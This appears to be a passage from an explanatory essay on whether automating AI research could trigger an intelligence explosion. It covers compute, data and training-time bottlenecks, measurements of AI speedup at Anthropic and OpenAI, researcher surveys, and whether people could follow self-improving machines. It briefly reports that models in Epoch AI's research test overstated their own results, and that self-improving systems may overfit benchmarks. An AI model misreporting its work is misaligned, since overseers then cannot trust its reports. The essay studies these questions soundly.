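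METR's time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If each doubling automates 60% of the research work that only people could do before, as *Efficiency vs Capability* calculates, a human share of 10% would shrink to 4% after one doubling and 1.6% after two. The strictest limit on acceleration would rise from 10 times to 25 and then to about 62 in less than nine months. That would ease the bottleneck quickly, but part of the trend came from growing compute. The calculation also assumes that a task's difficulty for machines depends on how long it takes a person. Some of the remaining work, such as deciding which research direction is worth a year's effort, may be hard for other reasons. Chan and colleagues note that no data exist on which tasks will resist automation or how strongly they would hold back the rest.

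Davidson and colleagues' simulation also covers more than software. It lets AI improve other technologies and lets growing output fund research, so it does not show that a company with a fixed stock of chips could achieve the same result. Wider cycles are more likely to keep accelerating, but each round takes longer. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives subjective odds that each kind of improvement would sustain the acceleration: about 50% for better software alone, about 65% for better chip designs and manufacturing methods, and about 80% for producing more chips.

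The hardware cycles depend on factories, electricity and public consent. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. AI companies also rely heavily on investors to pay for new chips, and their spending could eventually outgrow what the economy can afford.

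### Training runs that last for months

Even if a company had enough chips and needed no human work, a large model might take three months or more to train. If each new model is trained from scratch, each generation would take at least that long. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how much this would slow an intelligence explosion.

Developers can shorten the wait for a new model by making training more efficient, but they then have to choose between a faster run and a better model. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute, a company that used to train for 90 days can match its last model in nine days, or train for the full 90 and get a much better one. If it always trains for the full 90 days, the rounds never get shorter, and all of the acceleration has to come from larger gains in each round. Always choosing the shorter run would give it a new model every nine days,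 but no improvement from one to the next. In practice it would probably do something in between, and use post-training to improve its newest model while the next one is training.

A company could also run many experiments during the three months of a long training run. But the results would mostly benefit the next model, because changing the method halfway through a run can waste the work already done. The three-month floor makes a singularity within days or weeks very unlikely while companies train models as they do now. It is much less of an obstacle to fitting several years of progress into one year, which would take only four rounds if each achieved about as much as a year does today.

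### Where answers are easy to check

Models also need data to learn from, and developers have relied mainly on internet text and examples written by experts. According to a projection that Chan and colleagues cite, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Experts may struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

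In programming and mathematics, developers have found a way around both obstacles. A model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. The model therefore generates its own training data, and it can surpass its human teachers because the program only has to check answers, not produce them. If each check takes a second, one program can check more than 80,000 attempts a day.

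If a biologist needs two weeks for each experiment on whether a drug slows a tumour's growth, and each result determines the next experiment, she can run only 26 in a year, one after another. A laboratory can run many experiments side by side, but each costs money, and the results are noisier than those of a program that checks proofs. Simulations would help where scientists understand the biology well enough to write them. Elsewhere, running a model a thousand times faster would not make the cells grow faster.

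AI research is closer to programming than to biology. An agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result, all within a data centre. But a system that improves itself against a fixed set of benchmarks may become excellent at those benchmarks and little better at anything else.

Researchers disagree about how much of AI's past progress came from better data. Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of it did, including progress others credit to algorithms. Ho and Whitfill suggest that if he is right, a software-driven explosion could be less likely, because new algorithms alone would not be enough. They add that AI systems might improve the data themselves by filtering it, writing more varied problems or building better practice environments. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering gives a one-time gain, but that AI may be able to keep producing new material for the later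 stages of training.

Recent trends fit the idea that AI advances first in subjects where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration on several measures at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Epoch AI cautions that the measures lean towards programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much in subjects where answers are harder to check.

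### Faster at AI research, but not at everything

An intelligence explosion might therefore happen in some abilities and not in others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates narrow capabilities, which help AI systems find better algorithms, from broad ones, which make them useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones are part of the self-improvement cycle, so it could continue even if the systems never got better at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

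Each improvement in algorithms would probably raise broad capabilities somewhat, but by less each time if those capabilities also need data that the cycle doesn't produce. For example, suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles after 12 months, again after 6 more and again after 3 more, and these doublings raise a system's skill at some practical job by 8%, 2% and 0.5%. Skill at the job then improves more and more slowly even though the algorithms are improving faster.

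Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than an acceleration of everything. They would expect rapid progress in software, games and mathematics, and perhaps in computational chemistry, but slow progress in messier fields. A narrow acceleration could still do harm, since the skills used to write software also help in breaking into it. It could also spread to other fields. A system that only improved algorithms might discover how to make models learn from very few examples, or keep learning after deployment, and such models could pick up practical skills without huge amounts of data.

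Good and Kurzweil did not allow for this split. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine as better than people at every intellectual activity, so its abilities would already be broad when the explosion began. Kurzweil's first step requires only that machines match people at designing technology, but designing most technologies involves materials, users and factories as well as algorithms.

### A spurt that runs out

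An acceleration can also begin and then stop because AI speeds up only some parts of AI development. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI systems know how to improve only the second:

| Compute for the first process | Compute for the second | Total | Overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 25 | 75 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 5 | 55 | 1.8 |
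| 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 2.0 |

At first, improving the second process makes training as a whole noticeably more efficient. By the last row, the process is 100 times as efficient, but training as a whole is only twice as efficient, and improving the process further would add almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a *growth spurt*. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini was a small example, since speeding up one operation barely shortened the overall training time.

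Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Software as a whole may have far more room. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that once AI systems have automated AI research, efficiency could still rise by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching effective limits. At the recent pace of about one factor of ten a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress. Any single part of the software could be much closer to its limit.

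Some evidence suggests that agents run out of improvements. METR had agents try to make a small language model, NanoGPT, train faster, and compared the cost of their improvements with the cost of those made by people. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham compares the agents to apple pickers who quickly take all the fruit within reach, after which sending more pickers of the same height does not help. The agents' results come from a single run, and a more capable model could find further improvements, so they are better evidence about the agents METR tested than about their successors.

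Agents are likely to help most with work that can be tested quickly using little computing power, such as making existing code run faster, and least with work that requires a large training run to test, such as inventing a new network design. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, most past gains came from one new design, the Transformer, and the many small refinements after it added little. Agents that can only refine existing methods might therefore produce a burst of progress within a year or two, then stall until somebody invents a comparable new design.

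## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents were doing much of the daily work at the companies that build AI. Estimates of how much they help run from 1.4 times to eight times, largely because the estimates measure different things. Four measures are easy to confuse:

1. the share of the work that AI does
2. individual productivity, or how much more each researcher achieves with AI than without it
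3. the speed of the whole research programme, which also depends on compute for experiments
4. the pace of AI progress, which also depends on how fast training runs grow

A large speedup in one part of AI research usually produces a smaller speedup in the whole. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code, and an AI agent makes that half ten times as fast. If the other half takes as long as before, she finishes the same work in 55% of the time, making her 1.8 times as productive. If her experiments then have to wait for chips, the research programme speeds up by less than that.

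### How much of the work does AI do?

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase by May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent.

The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of how much it speeds up research. Compilers, which translate programmers' instructions into a form that chips can run, have produced almost all machine code for decades, but nobody concludes that they do almost all the programming. In September 2026 Anthropic therefore tried to measure AI's role in the rest of its research as well, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part in a task, to 5, where AI works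 with no human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning that it does most of the task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that the figure was below 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude then investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of AI involvement. Claude may be too generous or too strict in judging its own role, and the work it leads may matter more or less to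 progress than the rest.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long AI agents run. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Willison (2026) noted that the median had stayed at around $150 until late July and then rose steeply, and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

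Running time is a poor measure of output, because an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea still adds a full day to the total. The agents also still depend on people. OpenAI found that someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI nevertheless judged that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction.

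### What is eight times as much code worth?

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated the true gain, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him. He treated research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, meetings and reading results. In the simplest version of his model,

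productivity gain = *M*^*β*,

where *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. (This *β* has nothing to do with the one in the standard growth equation.) With *M* at 8 and *β* at one half, the gain is √8, or about 2.8 times, even if AI helps with nothing but code.

Several things could make the real gain smaller. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers' changes were about 1.8 times as long when they could use AI (plausible range 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.8 leaves a 4.4-fold increase, and a gain of about 2.1 times. AI may also help most with routine code that matters less, and people may use it to write things they never needed, such as an elaborate diagram of a project's tasks. Taking these effects into account, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times.

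His model also gives some evidence about bottlenecks. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding had taken half of everyone's time, then even instant coding would let researchers do only twice as much of the other work, so they could use only twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers write eight times as much, so either the proportions are flexible or much of the new code is not very useful.

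Surveys of researchers give higher numbers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would have with no AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about speed and value, which such polls tend to conflate. The median respondent said that AI made their tasks three times as fast but increased the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

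The two answers differ because people take on more work when it takes less effort. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Measured by speed, Claude saved four years of labour, but nobody would have spent that long on those errors, so the company gained the value of the fixes rather than the value of four years' work.

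People also misjudge their own speed. In an early-2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks 16 open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. AI has improved a lot since then, and METR later found it hard to run such trials because developers did not want to work without AI. But the gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is a reason to discount polls. In METR's survey, its own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed gains of ten times or more. It could see the work of two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

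The AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a stricter definition in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. By this definition, AI makes a company's employees four times as productive if the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without it. Redwood Research's best guess for Anthropic in the spring of 2026 was a factor of about 1.55, with low confidence.

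### From faster researchers to faster progress

Redwood Research also estimated how much faster researchers would speed up everything else. Its formula for research is

speed of research = (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45,

with both inputs counted relative to a world without AI assistance. It then assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and one third from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. With compute unchanged, researchers who work four times as fast make research 2.14 times as fast, and AI progress becomes ⅔ × 2.14 + ⅓, or about 1.76 times as fast. Applying the same steps to the other estimates gives:

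| Estimate of individual productivity | Gain | Speed of research | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's best guess | 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| Median in Anthropic's poll | 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| Needed to double the pace of progress | 5.3 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

An eightfold rise in code could therefore correspond to AI progress that is only 20% to 45% faster. The exponents are rough guesses. Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for researchers, and across that range a true fourfold gain would make AI progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic was more conservative in the spring. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times what it was seeing. That estimate requires an exponent of about 0.25 in Redwood Research's formula, and Redwood Research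 called it very hard to believe.

Both companies report the kind of bottlenecks the formula is meant to capture. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck, as has the capacity to pursue all of employees' new ideas and tools. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its figures for agent use. Its researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown greatly, so agents don't account for the whole increase.

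### Can AI do the research by itself?

Direct tests avoid relying on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. Results have been best on tasks with a precise goal set in advance. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible without changing what the code computes. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so they do not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. But the comparison between the models and the skilled person is fair because they all started from the same code.

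In a more open-ended test, also from April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents a problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study this by having a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. The strong model usually performs worse than if it had learned from correct answers. The agents' task was to close as much of that gap as possible. They proposed ideas, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings. They closed 97% of the gap in 800 total hours of work, with about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week.

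Suppose the weak supervisor scored 60 on some task and the strong model could reach 80 with correct answers. Closing 23% of the gap would give a score of 64.6, and closing 97% would give 79.4. The agents worked far more hours than the two people, but their time cost only about $22 an hour. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models the size Anthropic sells. An improvement that works only on small models is of limited use to a company trying to build a better successor.

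*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent one that people had devised and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could have invented it. The standard was higher than in Anthropic's safety test, which used a week of ordinary work by two researchers as its comparison. Epoch's test used a method that was probably one of the few successes among many human attempts.

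In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. The AI Scientist, a system that Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* in March 2026, covers the whole research process, from choosing an idea to writing the paper. One of its papers passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. That is an achievement for a system working alone, although workshops accept much weaker papers than the main conferences.

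In these tests, agents seem to have had more trouble with judgement than with engineering. Anthropic tried to measure judgement separately, using 129 moments from its researchers' own sessions when the person had taken a wrong turn. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared the proposal with what the person did. The best model of November 2025 had the better idea 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. On 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is therefore better evidence than the scores themselves. Models are getting better at choosing the next step, but good researchers still usually choose better.

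### Has AI progress itself become faster?

If AI is speeding up research a great deal, models should be improving faster than they used to. Anthropic points to the length of the tasks that models can complete, which now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. It gives three examples, which are too few to show whether improvement is speeding up. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, a model released a year later managed an hour and a half, and one released a year after that managed 12 hours. That is a 22-fold increase in the first year and an eightfold increase in the second. Both beat the older trend of a little over threefold a year, but growth slowed in the second year.

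Measurement is also reaching its limits. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the top of what METR's existing tasks can measure. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The most thorough attempt to detect an acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*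 (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where AI has long advanced fastest.

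Epoch AI found that capabilities also sped up in 2024, when people invented reasoning models, so an acceleration does not have to come from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

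If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Redwood Research's formula, that would require researchers to be nearly four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff had claimed. If the rise is only to 1.4, the figure for all developers, AI would have made progress about 1.3 times as fast and individual productivity would have doubled, in line with METR's survey. Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 looks low beside both productivity figures, but it dates from about six months earlier, before several new models. Estimates from individual work and estimates from finished models both indicate that AI has made a noticeable difference, but the effect could be anywhere from modest to very large.

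Outsiders cannot narrow down the speed-up much, because Anthropic removed from the published assessment a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called it plausible that the true figure was above two. Brinsa also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

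### Is the cycle strong enough to sustain itself?

Progress could run at twice its old speed without being close to an intelligence explosion. Companies are still adding staff and chips quickly, and AI may be multiplying the effect of those additions without being able to replace them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how much AI would have to help for the acceleration to become self-sustaining. Its condition is that

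*r* × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of software efficiency)

must exceed 1. The paper sets *r*, the returns to research effort, at 1. For the last term it uses 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen with training compute, which means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The gain per point must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that level, a doubling of efficiency raises capability by 4.5 points, those points roughly double research effort, and the extra effort is just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time.

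To estimate how much AI has helped, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers no benefit when the first model was released and made them four times as productive by the release of the second, so each point raised productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only about 48%. If *r* is 1 and β in the standard equation is also 1, each doubling would take about a third longer than the one before, and the cycle would fade unless companies kept adding people and chips.

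The 9% is generous, because the fourfold gain comes from Anthropic's poll and covers only people's work, not the compute that research also needs. If researchers were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point. But the threshold is also uncertain. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, an *r* of 1.89, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and the fourfold gain would be just enough to reach it. With an *r* of 0.83, the threshold would rise to nearly 19%. The comparison suggests that progress was not yet sustaining itself but was not far from the threshold.

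The gain per point also seems to be growing. An average over 16 points gives as much weight to early models that helped little as to recent ones that can work alone for hours. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company could test the condition with each new model. For instance, Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

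### What do AI researchers expect?

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of the evidence above existed. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the other five came from other companies and nonprofits.

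The researchers largely agreed about how automation would begin. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally runs whole projects. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included doubts that growth would become explosive. Eleven people mentioned limits on compute, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI would produce ideas easily but struggle to recognise the good ones, which fits the later results on research judgement.

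They disagreed most about whether there were any fundamental obstacles. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would need new concepts. Company researchers said that they had seen one sceptical argument after another turn out to be wrong, and that academics risked their reputations by taking the subject seriously. Sceptics replied that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate, and several people pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. Company researchers could be better informed because they have experience with unreleased models, but this selection and these incentives would make them optimistic even if they were wrong.

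The interviews cannot show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. They found some through papers on self-improvement and others through personal recommendations, so the group had probably thought about the subject more than most researchers. In *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues describe a similar division at an expert workshop held in July 2025. Some observers saw the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, and others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

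Numerical forecasts vary just as much. In a small METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that progress, measured by the combined growth of training compute and software efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

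Some of the people interviewed for Field and colleagues' study named signs that would change their minds. Several suggested watching the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and described a path from one or two hours in 2025 to research projects of 40 hours or more. One researcher at a leading company thought reaching 40 hours might take another five doublings. Within about eight months of the interviews, METR measured a length of at least 16 hours, which is more than half of those doublings.

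## Could people in principle follow what smarter machines do?

In Kurzweil's fifth step, machines improve themselves in a cycle that "unaided human intelligence will not be able to follow", as he wrote in the chapter that The Kurzweil Library reprints. People could fail to follow the cycle in four different ways:

| Why people fall behind | Example | Would a long pause let them catch up? |
|---|---|---|
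| Results come too fast | A new training method replaces the last one before anybody has learned it | Yes |
| There are too many results | Machines write more papers in a day than people can read in a lifetime | Yes |
| The ideas are too hard | A theory needs concepts that no human mind can form | No |
| Nobody can read the machine's workings | A model picks a good design, but its weights do not show why | Not without better tools |

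Suppose a researcher can understand any major advance after a month of study, but the advances start to arrive daily. After a year she has mastered 12 of 365, and the other 353 would take her about 29 more years.

The quantity of machine output is a separate problem. One leading company's chips can generate roughly ten trillion tokens a day, or about 7.5 trillion words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would read about 2.6 billion words in 60 years, so reading a single day's output would take nearly 2,900 such lifetimes. Most of it would not be worth reading, and many people could share the rest. Sharing the reading helps less when advances come quickly, because a person often has to learn one advance before the next makes sense.

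Faster thinking alone supports only the claims about speed and quantity. If machines thought like today's best mathematicians but a thousand times faster, their papers would be no harder to read than today's. Speed can indirectly make results hard to follow, because a result that rests on thousands of earlier ones may take a person more than a lifetime to reach, even if every step is easy. People have partly avoided this problem by finding shorter routes to old results. For example, students now learn in a year the calculus that mathematicians took two centuries to put on a firm footing.

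### People compared with animals

The best-known reason to expect people to fall behind is a comparison with animals. Vinge observed that animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because they have to try things out in the real world. People can simulate what would happen in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a change as radical as the one from "the lower animals" to people.

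Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a person's that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that differs in more than speed. A dog's mind running very fast might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching one human insight. If machines became strongly superhuman, people could be in the dog's position, and no pause would help them follow what the machines did.

Vinge's dog analogy shows what being left behind might be like, but it is weak evidence that this will happen. Vinge himself found it hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be. Unlike a dog, a person who fails to understand something can notice the gap and work on it by reading, asking questions or taking a course. Language and writing may have given people access to every idea, or only to many more ideas than dogs have.

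Kurzweil based his argument on the brain's fixed capacity, which is limited to about 100 trillion connections. In a talk published on the website Edge, he put the whole human race at 10²⁶ calculations per second and the machines of the time at about a millionth of that. He expected machines to overtake the human total around 2030. If their capacity then doubled every year, they would have a thousand times the human total ten years later.

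This is also an argument about speed and quantity, because a thousand times as many calculations might produce only a thousand times as many ordinary results. What people understand has changed enormously in the past 40,000 years, even though the brain has changed little.

Some critics doubted that change could become too fast for people to follow. Kurzweil replied that machines would be driving it by then. He is right up to a point, since nobody follows the billions of operations a chip performs each second, and the chip works anyway. But Kurzweil assumes that people will let the machines go ahead. If engineers insisted on understanding each redesign before allowing the next, and this took them a month, there could be at most 12 redesigns a year. People can therefore keep up if they are willing to slow the redesigns down.

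### Does the brain have built-in limits?

Several philosophers and scientists have argued that some ideas are permanently beyond people. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2019), in *The end of science?*, call them the "new mysterians" and set out their reasons. The linguist Noam Chomsky considers it a truism of biology that human minds have limits. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that natural selection did not favour the brainpower needed to understand the universe at large, since people's ancestors could reproduce without it. According to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, the structure of every finite mind rules out some thoughts. The philosopher Colin McGinn called such a limit *cognitive closure* and argued that people cannot grasp the explanation of consciousness.

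Fodor's argument applies to machines as well as brains. If it is right, machines are also limited in what they can understand, and people fall behind only if the machines' limits are wider than their own or different from them.

Boudry and colleagues reply that the mysterians confuse being unable to form a correct theory of something with having the theory but being unable to grasp it intuitively. For example, mathematicians can calculate how many edges a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, has without being able to picture it. The formula for *n* dimensions is *n* × 2^(*n* − 1), which gives 4 edges for a square, 12 for a cube and 32 for a tesseract. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of using "understanding" in both senses, which makes a feeling of bafflement seem to prove that no theory is possible.

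Intuition can also improve. Experts in quantum mechanics, Boudry and colleagues note, learn to sense that an answer is wrong before they calculate it, helped by analogies to familiar things such as waves. Boudry and colleagues also imagine alien anthropologists who visited the Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that creatures adapted to slow speeds and weak gravity would never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, because people later invented mathematics and instruments and pooled their knowledge. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect any limit to make each step harder rather than stop progress altogether. They add that anyone who calls a problem permanently mysterious has to show that no possible combination of aids would help.

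That is a fair demand to make of McGinn, who was certain. It has less force against the claim that machines will outrun people. If each advance takes people longer to absorb than the last while machines keep their pace, the gap widens even if people never reach a limit on what they can understand. Boudry and colleagues also count computers among the aids to human understanding. *Human intelligence*, a plain-language version of the argument in The Conversation, makes the answer depend on whether the question is about "bare, unaided brains".

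### Can people understand anything that can be explained?

The physicist David Deutsch goes further and holds that no explanation is beyond human reach. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum post, quotes the argument from his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Computers are *universal*, meaning that with enough time and memory, any of them can run any program that another can run. Deutsch says the same of brains. In his view, a better computer therefore differs from a brain only in speed and memory, and people can add both, as they have long done with pencil and paper. He argues that if another kind of mind could understand things that people could not, even with unlimited speed and memory, the world could not be explained. He considers that claim no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

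But a person could carry out a calculation without understanding it. To produce one token, a model that uses each of a trillion weights does roughly a trillion multiplications and a trillion additions. A clerk doing one operation a second would need about 63,000 years, and might still have no idea why the model produced that token. Some replies to the forum post make this point. Another reply defends Deutsch by noting that he treats universal computing and universal explaining as separate abilities. That means he hasn't confused them, but it also means that the mathematics of computers doesn't support his conclusion. He has to assume that people are universal explainers or find other evidence for it.

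Something that is possible in principle may still need more time or memory than anyone could ever have. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes a program that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table of every possible conversation. The table is finite, so the program is possible in principle, but the table would not fit inside the observable universe. Deutsch accepts that some calculations would outlast the universe. People could follow an explanation that took a million years to read only in the same sense that the table is possible.

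Dwarkesh Patel raised a more practical difficulty in *David Deutsch*, an interview for his podcast. He cited a literacy survey in which 21% to 24% of Americans could not do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could all learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, apart from people with damaged brains, they could if they acquired the necessary culture and wanted to, just as relatives of his had learned new languages when they were forced to migrate. Patel thought that differences in ability were a simpler explanation, and cited the similar test scores of identical twins who grew up apart. Deutsch replied that something nobody had measured might account for the similarity. Even if he is right, an idea has still outrun most people's understanding in practice if almost nobody will ever take the trouble to learn it.

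Deutsch's position is also hard to test. He once said that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery", according to Scientific American's *Is science infinite?*, and a defender could dismiss any lasting mystery as not worth understanding. His most persuasive point is that we know of no clearly explained idea that every human has failed to grasp, although all the explainers so far have been human.

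Deutsch disagrees with Kurzweil less than he seems to. He told Patel that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to think just as fast. Kurzweil expects this too. Deutsch's argument counts against the claim that people can never understand what machines do, but not against Kurzweil's claim about people without aids or enhancements.

### Distinctions that people have no word for

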